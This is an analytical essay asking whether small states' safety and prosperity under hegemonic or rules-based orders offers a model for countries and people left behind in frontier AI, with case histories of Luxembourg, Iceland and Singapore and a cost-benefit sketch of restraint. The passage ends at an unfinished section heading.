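# Small states under hegemonic and rules-based orders as a comparison for people and nations left behind in AI

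## The argument from small states, and what it would need to prove

A small state is one too weak to defend itself alone against a large neighbour or to set the terms of its dealings with large powers. Luxembourg, Singapore and Iceland are small states, and they are among the richest and most secure countries in the world. They offer a comparison for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies in the United States and China hold a long lead over everyone else. If a country can live well without any hope of defeating a large attacker, perhaps a country that has fallen far behind in AI could too, and perhaps so could a person who has no advanced AI in a society that runs on it.

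The figures below are rounded and refer to 2025. Income means gross domestic product (GDP) per head at market exchange rates, as estimated by the International Monetary Fund.

| | Population | Income per head | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 680,000 | about $140,000 | about 1,000 soldiers |
| Singapore | 6.1 million | about $94,000 | about 50,000 on active duty, mostly conscripts, and some 250,000 reservists |
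| Iceland | 390,000 | over $90,000 | no standing army; a coast guard |

Luxembourg's income per head is somewhat inflated because more than 200,000 people commute in from France, Belgium and Germany and add to its output without counting in its population. Income per head also has little to do with relative power, which is what an actor can do to others, or prevent them from doing, compared with what they can do to it. Luxembourg produces more than twice as much per person as Germany, but its economy is about a fiftieth of the size.

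Being a small, weak state was much more dangerous within living memory than it is now. On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded Luxembourg, and on the same day Britain landed troops in neutral Iceland. Japan took Singapore, then a British colony, in February 1942. Singapore has since built a serious army, but Luxembourg and Iceland are about as weak beside the great powers as they were then, so their own strength can't explain why they are safer.

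### The four premises

Writers on AI usually give only pieces of the argument. In full it has four premises:

1. Some states with negligible relative power are safe and rich.
2. Protections that do not rest on their own strength explain this.
3. People or nations far behind in AI would be weak in the same way.
4. Those protections would work for them too.

The conclusion is that a decline in relative power need not be harmful.

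"Far behind in AI" means far behind frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Because frontier models keep improving, a country can have better AI every year and still fall further behind. A ministry with last year's models is better equipped than any ministry was five years ago, but it is still at a disadvantage against a rival with this year's models.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, comes close to the conclusion in a plan for the middle powers, here meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China. The plan starts from a scenario in which American companies build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the United States comes to produce about 99% of world GDP. If the American systems reliably refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, citizens of the middle powers could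 be very rich in absolute terms and live free of American interference, even though their countries had lost nearly all their economic weight. Forethought treats this as a fallback that the middle powers would have to negotiate while they still have leverage. By default, it expects them to lose out badly.

An individual is hopelessly weak against everyone else combined, yet most people in a well-run state do not live in fear, because the law protects them and their property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a paper about how humanity might gradually lose influence, applies a similar hope to an economy in which no human earns wages. People who own capital would still draw an income from it, AI could invest it for them, and if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those at more than 50% and give the money to humans. But the notes concede that the whole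 process points strongly towards concentrated economic power, and that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, which would leave everyone else dependent on the tax.

Some weak states are safe and rich, but three well-chosen examples are poor evidence of how weak states usually fare. Why these three are safe is less clear. Political scientists call the political, economic or societal protection that a small state gets from larger states or international organisations "shelter", and Iceland, which has no army, plainly relies on it. Singapore may owe some of its safety to its own strength, because its conscripts and reservists could not defeat a great power but could inflict heavy losses on an attacker. A country far behind in AI might have no comparable way to deter an attack.

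Being small and being far behind in AI are also probably different kinds of weakness. A small state today generally has the same sorts of weapons, medicines and machines as a large one, only fewer of them. A country far behind in AI could lack the decisive technology altogether, like many of the societies that industrial powers conquered in the nineteenth century.

Whether the protections would carry over to the AI case depends partly on what kind of international order supplies them. In a hegemonic order, one dominant state largely sets and enforces the rules. In a rules-based order, agreed rules and institutions limit even strong states, at least in part. The order after 1945 had elements of both. Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026) recounts that the United States emerged from the war as the clear economic and military superpower and imposed a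 rules-based order that worked through organisations such as the United Nations. It also reports the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's remark that everyone knew this story was at least partly a lie. A small state that relies on a hegemon depends on one government's continued interest in keeping the peace, while one that relies on rules needs strong states to face consequences for breaking them. A very large lead in AI could reduce those consequences, and it could also change the hegemon's interests.

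Trade may also give small states some protection. *AI Rights for Human Safety* borrows the idea from international relations that countries that trade tend to stay at peace because they gain far more from trade than from war, and applies it to humans and AI systems. It proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that both sides profit from dealing with each other. This works only while the weaker side has something the stronger side wants to buy. Iceland has fish, cheap electricity and a useful position in the North Atlantic. It is much less clear what a country without advanced AI could sell in a world where AI does most of the work.

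Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer of their own to tax and regulate, and argues that these countries face the biggest risks to their economic welfare and physical security. Those risks remain even if the AI built in San Francisco is well aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend. The risks may grow, because AI that works well for its makers adds to their lead.

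The conclusion, "need not be harmful", is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only one possible path on which the weak do well. A government deciding whether it can safely fall behind needs to know how likely that path is, and the weak states that fared badly are as relevant to that question as Luxembourg is.

### Four ways of doing fine

"Doing fine" can refer to at least four goods. Security means that nobody attacks a country or coerces it by force. Prosperity is income and what it buys. Influence is the ability to shape others' decisions that affect one's own life. Freedom from domination means that nobody has the power to interfere at will.

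Prosperity is the good most compatible with relative decline, as some arithmetic on Forethought's scenario illustrates. A country's income is its share of world output multiplied by the total. The United States now produces roughly 26% of world output and the rest of the world 74%. If the rest of the world's share fell to 1%, world output would have to grow 74-fold (0.74 divided by 0.01) for it to keep its current income. If world output grew a thousandfold, the rest of the world would be between 13 and 14 times richer than today. So the losers in relative terms could do very well if growth were enormous. This calculation leaves out whatever growth cannot multiply, above all land, for which the owners of the other 99% could outbid everyone else.

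Influence is harder to keep with a share of 1%. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI and the middle powers, doubts that a country without access to frontier AI would still count as sovereign. In an interview that Tom Reed introduced for an online forum, he worries that the dominant power might one day want a piece of land, a military base or a resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. Such a country might look as comfortable as Luxembourg until that happened.

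The argument takes its account of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over how it uses that power. The dominating party need never interfere. The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order that the slave resents, but the slave can still act only as the master allows and has every reason to keep the master in a good mood. By the same reasoning, interference is not always domination. A tax does not dominate the people who pay it if they have real control over the government that levies it.

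Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends the idea of non-domination from persons to peoples. In his ideal world, no state dominates its own members, and no other state, international agency or multinational corporation dominates any people. Including corporations matters for AI because a country may depend on a foreign company for its models as much as on a foreign government.

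Bhutan's relationship with India shows how a state can be treated kindly and still be dependent. In a 1949 treaty, India promised not to interfere in Bhutan's internal administration, and Bhutan agreed to be guided by India's advice in its foreign relations. India later paid for much of Bhutan's development and bought its hydropower, and in 2007 the two governments dropped the clause about guidance. Then in July 2013, days before a general election in Bhutan, India stopped subsidising the cooking gas and kerosene it sold there. Indian officials said the subsidy arrangement had expired. Many Bhutanese took it as a rebuke to their government for seeking closer ties with China, and the subsidy returned soon after that government lost the election. Bhutan was at peace and growing richer throughout, but whatever India intended, its decision could still double the price of cooking fuel during an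 election campaign.

Even if only results matter, a power nobody uses can do harm, because dependent states change their behaviour in advance. A government that knows its supplier could cut off its fuel or AI will hesitate to sign a treaty the supplier dislikes, even if the supplier makes no threat. Pettit holds that only representative states, those that speak for their people, have a valid complaint against domination. *The Domination of States* argues instead that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how they are governed, whether or not the present government represents them. On this view, the citizens of an autocracy lose something when a foreign power gains control over their rulers. That seems right, and many of the countries without frontier AI are autocracies.

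The argument can succeed for one of these goods and fail for another. In Forethought's hopeful outcome, the middle powers are rich, and they are secure because American AI refuses to attack them, but they have hardly any influence. Whether they are free from domination depends on whether the United States could change its mind. To rule that out, Forethought says, Washington would have to be unable to attack even if it retrained the AI, built a stronger one or passed new laws. This is close to Pettit's condition. It would also mean permanently handing military and political power to the AI, which might only replace one possible dominator with another.

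### Harari on Qatar

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a widely read version of the observation about small states in *Nexus* (2024), where he uses it as a warning. His example in chapter 11 is Qatar, which has about 300,000 citizens, is the world's third-largest exporter of natural gas and plays a much larger part in Middle Eastern politics than its size would suggest. The gas is the obvious source of this influence, and Harari points out that in a different international setting it would have made Qatar the first target of any conqueror. As of 2024, Qatar's bigger neighbours and the great powers were letting it keep its riches, which Harari takes as a sign that the world has entered a postimperial era. If the international system is a jungle, he writes, it is one where "tigers allow fat chickens to live in relative safety".

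Harari also cites Tonga, Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Solomon Islands, whose populations range from 11,000 to 740,000. They won aid and concessions in the early 2020s because China and the United States were competing for them, whereas Qatar kept its gas because strong states held back. Harari treats both as evidence of the same era, but restraint and rivalry need not last equally long. The weak stop benefiting from rivalry once one side has clearly won, and a large enough lead in AI would be one way to win.

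Harari warns that the postimperial era could end. Computers make it easier to concentrate information and power, so a few empires, or a single one, might control the world more tightly than the British or Soviet empire did, and Qatar and Tonga would become colonial possessions again. This might not require conquest. Harari imagines someone in Beijing or San Francisco, twenty years from now, who holds the complete personal history of every politician, journalist, colonel and chief executive in another country, and asks whether that country would still be independent. On Pettit's account it fairly clearly would not be, even if nobody had attacked it and it was prosperous.

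Harari was blunter in a 2025 interview with The Week, *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans*. He said that autonomous weapons would make existing armies obsolete and that the countries leading in AI would be able to dominate and exploit everybody else. Even India could not keep up on its own, he said, and Sri Lanka or Bangladesh would have no chance. He proposed that such countries pool their research and agree on common rules. His forecast rests mainly on the parallel with the industrial revolution. On this view, weak states can be safe and rich, but whatever keeps them safe would not survive the arrival of powerful AI.

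Qatar has become a more awkward example since the book came out. A photograph in Middle East Monitor's *Qatar Chooses Geography Over Ideology in Its Iran Diplomacy* (2026) shows air defences destroying an Iranian missile over Doha on 28 February 2026. By June, *Qatar Demonstrates it is a Dependable and Valuable Ally* (Flanagan, 2026) described a country that had absorbed missile strikes on its energy infrastructure while trying to negotiate an end to the war. No neighbour annexed Qatar, so the narrow claim that strong states no longer annex rich weak ones still holds, but the "relative safety" looks considerably weaker than it did in 2024.

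Restraint may never have been what protected Qatar. Its own defences provided some of the protection, and the country's intelligence chief has since described overhauling the whole system in six hours, according to Euronews' *Qatar revamped its entire defence system in six hours, intelligence chief reveals* (2026). The commentator Ayoub (2026) argues in *How Qatar made itself impossible to punish* that hosting American forces, Hamas and the region's back channels has made Qatar too useful as a mediator for Washington or its rivals to punish seriously. The missiles count against the strong form of that claim. But if it is partly right, Qatar is safe because it provides a service that more powerful states want, and that protection will last only as long as they want it.

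## How Luxembourg, Singapore and Iceland gained protection, and what they paid

Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, has developed shelter theory, a general account of what small states get from stronger ones and what they give up in return. His main case is Iceland. The theory bears on the argument's second premise, that some weak states are safe and rich because of protections other than their own strength.

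### Shelter theory

In *A small state in world politics* (2018), Thorhallsson describes the three kinds of shelter. Political shelter is diplomatic or military backing from another state or an international organisation, and it includes rules and norms that restrain stronger states. Economic shelter can be direct aid, cheap loans, a shared currency or access to a bigger market. Societal shelter is the flow of people and ideas from abroad, which a small population needs because it can't train every specialist or invent everything it uses.

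Shelter can help before, during and after a crisis. A defence treaty may deter an attack, an emergency loan may stop a run on the banks, and an open border lets people who have lost their jobs look for work in a neighbouring country.

In standard alliance theory, states differ in power but all want to survive. They ally against a threat, or occasionally side with it, and the alliance weakens when the threat fades. In *The Theory of Shelter*, Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) treat small states as different in kind, because their markets, civil services and pools of talent are too small to run a modern country unaided. A small state may therefore want a partner even when nobody threatens it. It also gains more than a large state from joining an international organisation, because formal rules discourage strong members from cheating.

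The two theories differ most clearly about what happens once a threat has gone. After American forces left in 2006, Iceland faced no imminent military threat, but it kept seeking political shelter for years. This fits shelter theory only slightly better, because a country without an army has good reason to seek protection from future threats, and Thorhallsson himself attributes the search to how Icelanders saw their own position.

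Patrons attach conditions to shelter, and the small state may have to support policies it dislikes or accept more foreign influence than its citizens want. But Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if its benefits to the small state outweigh its drawbacks. Under that definition, a patron that exploits its client is not providing shelter, so a weak state can't learn from the theory how often patrons turn out to be good ones. *A theory of shelter* (2018), a chapter in a book on Iceland's external affairs, also counts favourable market access and help with administration as shelter. Almost every country gets some support of that kind, which makes it hard to refute the claim that small states need shelter to prosper. The histories of the three states are more informative, because they show particular protections working or failing.

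### Luxembourg: a guarantee that failed and one that has held

Luxembourg belonged to the German Confederation, a defensive league of German states, from 1815, and a Prussian garrison manned its fortress. Kolnberger's *Forever small?* (2024) credits the garrison with stopping Belgium from absorbing the whole country in the 1830s, although Belgium took the western half. The Confederation collapsed in 1866. The next year Napoleon III of France tried to buy Luxembourg from its grand duke, who was also king of the Netherlands. Prussia objected, and the two powers nearly went to war.

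A conference in London settled the quarrel by denying Luxembourg to both sides. Prussia withdrew its garrison, Luxembourg agreed to pull down the fortress, and the great powers guaranteed its neutrality permanently. Kolnberger stresses that the powers did this for their own reasons, since a neutral Luxembourg gave them one less thing to fight over. Their restraint allowed the country to become a full state.

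Within weeks of signing the guarantee, British ministers told Parliament that it was collective, so Britain had to act only if all the other guarantors did too. That could never happen if one of the guarantors was the attacker. The arrangement survived the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, when neither side occupied Luxembourg, but on 2 August 1914 Germany seized the country for its railways into France. When the French ambassador in London raised the matter, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, referred him to the ministers' 1867 interpretation. On 4 August Britain went to war over Belgium, whose neutrality it considered itself bound to defend.

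Germany occupied Luxembourg during the First World War but left the grand duchess and her government in office. The second occupation, which began in May 1940, was far worse. Germany effectively annexed the country, merged it into a Nazi administrative district and conscripted more than 10,000 of its young men.

After the war Luxembourg gave up neutrality, and no country has attacked it since. It removed neutrality from its constitution in 1948, helped found NATO in 1949, and then helped found the European Coal and Steel Community and the European Economic Community, the forerunners of today's European Union (EU).

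Luxembourg was as weak as before, but it now had a better promise of protection. Article 5 of the NATO treaty obliges each ally to help individually, without waiting for the rest, although each chooses "such action as it deems necessary". NATO also built a joint command and kept large American forces in West Germany, so some of the help was already in place before any attack.

Germany, the likely attacker, changed even more. It had lost the war, and the victors occupied and divided it. West Germany then joined the same organisations as Luxembourg and put its coal and steel under a shared authority. It also ended its rivalry with France, which had given armies a reason to cross Luxembourg. Western Europeans now had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and nuclear weapons made any war between the blocs far more dangerous. All this happened within about a decade, so we can't tell from Luxembourg's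 history alone how much each change contributed to its safety.

The change in Germany probably mattered most. The guarantee of 1867 depended on the guarantors' willingness to keep it, and it failed when the strongest of them wanted to march through Luxembourg. NATO has never had to defend a small member against a leading one, and such an attack would put the other allies in much the same position as Grey. Kolnberger calls European integration the strongest source of Luxembourg's security today, but he ties it to the weak nationalism and economic success of the EU's members, and adds "so far".

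Membership also gave Luxembourg a say it never had as a neutral. It has six seats in the European Parliament, one for about every 113,000 inhabitants, while Germany has one for about every 870,000. It can veto EU treaty changes and common tax rules, and three of its prime ministers have later led the European Commission.

### Iceland: useful, then less useful

Iceland had declared itself permanently neutral in 1918. In May 1940, about 750 British marines landed to keep Germany from taking the island first. Iceland's government protested and then cooperated. American troops began to replace the British in July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war, under an agreement that also covered trade and economic aid. The occupiers spent so much money that, by Thorhallsson's account, Iceland ended the war as one of the world's wealthiest nations.

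In 1945 the United States asked to lease bases in Iceland for 99 years, and the government refused. Iceland joined NATO in 1949 on the understanding that no foreign troops would be stationed there in peacetime. The Korean War changed the government's mind, and in 1951 it signed a defence agreement with the United States that is still in force. American forces returned to the airfield at Keflavik. Iceland also received more Marshall aid per head than any other country, and in the late 1950s the United States gave it nearly the same amount again.

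Iceland became a difficult ally and benefited from it. In the cod wars, four disputes with Britain between the early 1950s and 1976, it extended its fishing limits from 3 nautical miles to 4, then 12, 50 and finally 200. Fish made up most of Iceland's exports, and British trawlers had worked those waters for generations. When Britain closed its ports to Icelandic fish after the first extension, Iceland found another buyer in the Soviet Union, signing a long-term trade agreement in 1953, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency*. Ingimundarson (2017) notes that the Soviet Union suddenly became Iceland's biggest trading partner in the mid-1950s, when Iceland's government included a pro-Soviet party that opposed the American base.

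In the later disputes, Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets, the Royal Navy sent frigates, and British and Icelandic ships rammed each other, though both countries were NATO allies. Vasquez and Owsiak recount that during the 1971–73 crisis Iceland threatened to leave NATO and evict the Americans from Keflavik, and that Britain gave way. Steinsson, who classes Iceland as a microstate, concludes that it essentially won all four disputes against a great power.

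Iceland's victories depended on its value to NATO in tracking the Soviet navy. To reach the open Atlantic, Soviet submarines had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and NATO tracked them partly from Iceland. The United States cared much more about that than about British trawlers. It also helped that fish mattered far more to Iceland than to Britain, and that by the mid-1970s many countries were claiming 200-mile zones.

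International law helped Iceland less. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not unilaterally shut British vessels out of the 50-mile zone, but Iceland, which had never accepted the case, ignored the judgment. The cod wars look more like the success of a client whose patron needed it than a triumph of the weak in a rules-based order, though they are sometimes described that way. Thorhallsson similarly writes that American backing let Iceland avoid many of the costs of complying with international rules.

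The threat to expel the Americans was also harder for Iceland to make than it seemed from London. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the American base often accounted for nearly 10% of Iceland's national income and 20% of its foreign-currency earnings. When the government threatened to close the base in 1973, a petition to keep it drew 55,000 signatures, about one for every four Icelanders.

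This leverage faded after the Soviet Union collapsed. In March 2006 the United States announced that it would withdraw its fighter jets and close the base, and the last troops left that September. Iceland had objected strongly but had little left to threaten with. The 1951 agreement remained, and other NATO members took turns sending jets to patrol Iceland's airspace.

The next disappointment came two years later. In October 2008, Iceland's three big banks, whose assets had grown to about ten times the country's GDP, collapsed within a week. The central bank asked the American Federal Reserve for a currency swap, in which one central bank lends its currency to another. The Federal Reserve had given swaps to Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, but it refused Iceland. The American ambassador warned Washington that Iceland might turn to Russia for a loan and suggested that the United States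 step in. Thorhallsson reports that officials in Washington offered nothing, and that some were relieved when Moscow hinted that it might lend the money. In the end, Russia did not make the loan.

Iceland borrowed about $2.1 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and $2.5 billion from the Nordic countries, with smaller loans from Poland and the Faroe Islands. Britain and the Netherlands had compensated their own savers for about €4 billion lost in Icesave, an online bank operated from Iceland. They held up the IMF programme to press Iceland to repay them. The Nordic governments joined them because, in Thorhallsson's reading, they valued ties with Britain, the Netherlands and the EU more than ties with Iceland.

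Iceland benefited more from rules this time. Its voters twice rejected a repayment deal, and in January 2013 the EFTA Court, which hears cases about Iceland's obligations in the EU's single market, ruled that the state did not have to cover the losses. The common Nordic labour market also helped. Thousands of Icelanders left to find work, mostly in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which eased the burden on the state.

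Thorhallsson and Steinsson compare Iceland with Ireland, which was in the EU and the euro area and received help faster. Ireland took on enormous debts to rescue its banks, but Iceland let its banks fail and its currency fall, and recovered fairly quickly. More shelter would have reduced the initial damage, but it might also have committed Iceland to a worse policy.

### Iceland's choices in 2026

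Iceland is still NATO's only member without armed forces, but it has begun to take defence more seriously. The government aims to spend 1.5% of GDP on defence by 2035, and in October 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent on defence cooperation with Germany. On 3 February 2026 parliament approved a policy on protecting the country against military threats, which the foreign ministry published in English as *Parliamentary Resolution on a Defence and Security Policy* (2026). *Centring Security in a Peripheral State* (Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir, 2026) describes a strategy of calling the United States reliable while building up other ties.

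Russia's invasion of Ukraine started this shift, and Donald Trump added to it. In January 2026 he confused Iceland with Greenland, which he was threatening to take from Denmark. Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir report that some Icelanders feared the United States might attack Greenland from their island. That month, Trump's nominee for ambassador to Iceland joked that the country would become the 52nd American state, with himself as governor.

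The government brought forward a referendum on reopening membership talks with the EU, and on 29 August voters rejected the talks by 52.8% to 47.2%. Supporters had argued that EU members would stand by Iceland if Trump turned his attention to it. According to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026), opponents talked mostly about fishing and sovereignty, and pointed out that Iceland already had the single market and passport-free travel. The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026) predicts no new discussion of membership before 2028 at the earliest. The result is only weak evidence that Icelanders trust the United States, since many voters saw little to gain.

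The United States has meanwhile turned its attention back to Iceland. In August, American troops and other NATO forces gathered at Keflavik for an exercise that also celebrated the anniversary of the defence agreement, according to Seapower Magazine's *Exercise Northern Viking 2026 Marks 75 Years of U.S.-Iceland Defense Cooperation* (2026). In October the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, came to Reykjavik and offered assurances that would have seemed unnecessary a few years earlier. PBS News' *Cold War memories stir Rubio in Iceland as he champions diplomacy* (2026) reports that he tried to reassure his hosts that the administration had no designs on the island. Iceland Review's *Rubio Says US Military Expansion Requires Iceland’s Consent* (2026) reports that he said any larger American military presence would need Iceland's consent.

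### Singapore: an army as well

Singapore's leaders never believed that shelter would be enough. The city became independent on 9 August 1965, when Malaysia expelled it after two years of federation. It had about 1.9 million people and two infantry battalions with many Malaysian soldiers, and it piped in most of its water from Malaysia. Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister, later wrote that Malaysia's leader had spoken of turning off the water if Singapore's foreign policy harmed Malaysian interests. Indonesia was still waging a low-level conflict against Malaysia, and Indonesian saboteurs had killed three people with a bomb in central Singapore that March.

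British bases protected Singapore and generated about a fifth of its economy. In January 1968 the British government, which was short of money, announced that it would withdraw its forces by the end of 1971. Singapore had introduced conscription the year before, with Israeli officers secretly advising on the new army. Men still serve for about two years and then train as reservists into middle age, and the country spends roughly 3% of GDP on defence.

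Lee explained the strategy by saying that big fish eat small fish, small fish eat shrimps, and Singapore had to become a poisonous shrimp. The army had to be able to inflict more damage on an invading neighbour than the island was worth, but it did not need to be able to win a long war. Singapore later bought enough aircraft, submarines and armour to hope to defeat a regional attacker.

Singapore also built ties with several powers at once. In 1971 Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed to consult with Singapore and Malaysia if anyone attacked either of them, which brought Malaysia, Singapore's most worrying neighbour, into the same arrangement. American ships and aircraft have used bases in Singapore since 1990, but the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. China is Singapore's largest trading partner. Singapore can disappoint one of these partners without losing everything, but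 it can't count on any of them to fight for it.

Singapore has supported international law with unusual consistency, even when that meant opposing its friends. It condemned Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, voted at the United Nations to deplore the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, and imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the final negotiations on the law of the sea, which guarantees ships passage through the straits the city depends on. In 2008 the International Court of Justice awarded Singapore an islet that Malaysia had claimed, and Malaysia accepted the ruling.

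It is hard to tell whether the army kept Singapore safe. Nobody has attacked the country, but a successful deterrent leaves no record of the attack it prevented. Malaysia and Indonesia also had good economic reasons for peace and plenty of troubles at home, and the American navy was never far away. Singapore and Iceland are still worth comparing, because each lost a resident protector. Iceland replaced the Americans with more shelter, and could do this because it lies far from any hostile neighbour. Singapore built an army because its neighbours had troops nearby and recent grievances.

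Shelter alone has worked for Iceland so far. It failed Luxembourg twice, when the country lay between two powers preparing for war, and Singapore's leaders were unwilling to test it. So the second premise of the argument fits Singapore only in part. Even in Singapore, strength and shelter are hard to separate, because the air force flies American jets and does much of its training abroad for lack of airspace at home. If its suppliers stopped sending parts, the country's deterrent would gradually weaken.

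### Why small countries need not be poor

Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue that small states suffer severe economic disadvantages, including lower productivity. This is unsurprising, because a factory with only 400,000 possible customers can't run at an efficient scale, and a small workforce can't specialise very far.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore showed why the disadvantage of being small can disappear. In their model, a large country has a bigger home market and spreads the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but more people with different wishes have to live under the same policies. Without trade, a small country is poor because its firms can sell only at home. Free trade lets them sell to everyone, so having a small population matters far less.

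Suppose, for illustration, that income per head rises by 5% whenever the market doubles. Germany has about 84 million people and Luxembourg 680,000, so without any trade Germany's market would be about 124 times as large. That is nearly seven doublings, which alone would make Germans about 40% richer. Now suppose both countries trade within the EU, which has 450 million people, and a foreign customer is worth half as much to a firm as one at home because of distance, language and paperwork. Luxembourg's effective market is then 225 million people and Germany's 267 million. The income gap shrinks to about 1%, and it would disappear if there were no barriers at all.

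Trade doesn't remove the fixed costs of government, which small states spread over fewer people. If services such as embassies, a parliament and a statistics office cost €1 billion a year in any country, each German would pay about €12 and each Luxembourger about €1,470. Small states save money by sharing services. For example, Belgian embassies represent Luxembourg in many countries, and Luxembourg doesn't need its own air force because it belongs to NATO. On defence, Alesina and Spolaore argued that small countries become more viable as the world becomes more peaceful.

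Luxembourg joined the German customs union in 1842. Kolnberger estimates that its share of the union's revenue made up about a quarter of the government's annual income. In the 1870s, Luxembourg required mining companies to smelt at least a third of the iron ore they mined there within the country. The larger market, along with foreign capital and expertise, turned a farming country into an industrial one. But Prussia supervised the customs service, so Luxembourg had given up control of its trade policy to gain access to the market.

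Cross-country data are consistent with the model. William Easterly and Aart Kraay (2000) found that countries with fewer than a million people were richer per head than larger countries in the same region. Most of this advantage came from higher productivity, which is the opposite of what Thorhallsson and Steinsson suggest. The small countries grew about as fast as others, but their growth varied more from year to year, partly because their heavy trade exposed them to swings in world prices. Easterly and Kraay still judged that openness was, on balance, good for small countries' growth.

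Andrew Rose (2006) looked for effects of population on a wide range of economic and social outcomes in more than 200 countries and territories. Small countries traded more, but otherwise he found little systematic difference.

Neither study shows that becoming small would make a country rich. Both cover only the small countries that still exist, and neighbours may have annexed poor or defenceless ones long ago. Some small states also earn money in ways that a large one can't copy. Luxembourg is home to investment funds worth more than €5 trillion, partly because of its tax rules. A small country with low taxes gains more from the foreign money it attracts than it loses in tax from its own residents, but Germany would lose more than it gained.

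Even so, the findings count strongly against the idea that small size itself causes poverty, and they also suggest where shelter theory is right. Small open economies do well in an average year but suffer badly in a crisis, so they have more need of an emergency lender. Iceland's output fell by about a tenth after the 2008 crash. Small economies also depend on other governments keeping markets open to them. No army can protect Singapore's exports and imports, which are together worth about three times its GDP.

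### The price of protection

Each of the three countries gave up some freedom to set its own policy in return for protection. Iceland joined Western sanctions on Russia in 2014. The following year Russia, which had been buying about 10% of Iceland's marine product exports, banned most Icelandic fish. Iceland's government considered dropping the sanctions but kept them because it needed the United States for defence and the EU for trade. According to Thorhallsson, it compromised by continuing to apply the sanctions but no longer signing the EU's public declarations about them. A Russian official told him that Iceland had not been sovereign when it decided to take part. The remark is self-serving, since Russia imposed the counter-sanctions, but Iceland did have less freedom of choice than a large country would have had.

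Iceland gave up more for access to the single market. It belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the market to three countries outside the EU. It has to adopt the relevant EU laws but has no seat in the European Parliament or among the ministers who pass them. It also adopted the free movement of capital without limiting how far its banks could expand, which contributed to the crash. The agreement would have allowed such limits, and Norway imposed them.

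Luxembourg could not preserve its bank secrecy indefinitely either, even as a full EU member with a vote. After years of pressure from larger members and the United States, it agreed in 2013 to report foreign savers' interest income to their home governments automatically.

Singapore has secured more independence than the other two through higher taxes and about two years of compulsory national service for young men. Larger states can still put pressure on it. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs seized nine of its armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and held them for two months. China was angry about Singapore's military ties with Taiwan and its support for an international ruling on the South China Sea.

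Dependence can also hurt a small state when the stronger partner has no hostile intent. Luxembourg shared a currency with Belgium for most of the twentieth century. In February 1982 Belgium devalued it by 8.5% after barely consulting Luxembourg. The devaluation was meant to help Belgian industry, but it hurt Luxembourg's savers and importers. Luxembourg responded by setting up its own monetary authority. In Iceland, the American base was the most bitterly contested question in domestic politics for much of the Cold War, and the people whose income depended on it had strong reasons to want it to stay.

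A patron can also decide to leave, as Britain did in Singapore in 1968 and the United States did in Iceland in 2006. Both left because their own budgets or strategies had changed, not because of anything the small state had done. Relying on open markets is no safer. In April 2025 the United States put a 10% tariff on most goods from Singapore, although the two countries had signed a free-trade agreement that took effect in 2004 and the United States sold more to Singapore than it bought.

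Thorhallsson recommends organisations over single patrons for this reason. Members share the burden, follow common rules and find it harder to abandon a treaty with many partners than a promise to one. The record since 1945 mostly supports him, and Luxembourg is the best example. Iceland's experience is more mixed. The EFTA Court protected it from two much larger states, but those states had earlier used their influence in the IMF to put pressure on it. Late in 2025 the EU imposed tariffs on silicon products from outside the EU and did not exempt Iceland, which regarded the tariffs as a breach of the single-market agreement. Iceland had lobbied hard against them, but as a non-member it had no vote. It delayed signing a security and defence partnership with the EU in protest, then signed it on 18 March 2026 (EEAS, *Joint Press Release on the signature of the Security and Defence Partnership*,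 2026).

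## Why a strong state may leave a weak one alone

Treaties and memberships protect a small state only if stronger states have reasons to respect them. A rough cost-benefit test helps to sort those reasons. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established model. A strong state will hold back from conquering a weak neighbour as long as

V − C − S − R < T

The left side is the net gain from conquest, and the right side is the gain from leaving the neighbour independent.

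| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | what the strong state could extract after conquest | 40 |
| C | the cost of fighting and of holding the territory | 15 |
| S | the expected punishment by other states | 20 |
| R | the trust lost among its other partners | 10 |
| T | the value of continued dealings with an independent neighbour | 20 |

S is 20 because there is a 50% chance that other states impose a loss of 40. The left side is 40 − 15 − 20 − 10 = −5. The strong state would lose 5 from conquest and gain 20 from peace, so it does better by leaving the weak state alone.

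In this example, the strong state would still do better by holding back if any one of the reasons for restraint (C, S, R or T) fell to zero and the rest stayed the same. If any two fell to zero, it would do better by conquering, except that losing C and R would leave the two choices exactly tied. With no punishment and no lost trust, for instance, conquest would bring in 25, compared with 20 from peace.

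C is the term that a weak state can raise by its own military effort, as Singapore has done. For a country with no army, C may be close to zero, but that raises the left side only to 10, so a defenceless state can in principle be safe if the other terms are large enough. But the terms tend to rise and fall together. A state that pulled far ahead of all others could conquer its neighbours more easily and would also have less to fear from anyone who objected.

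### Whether conquest pays

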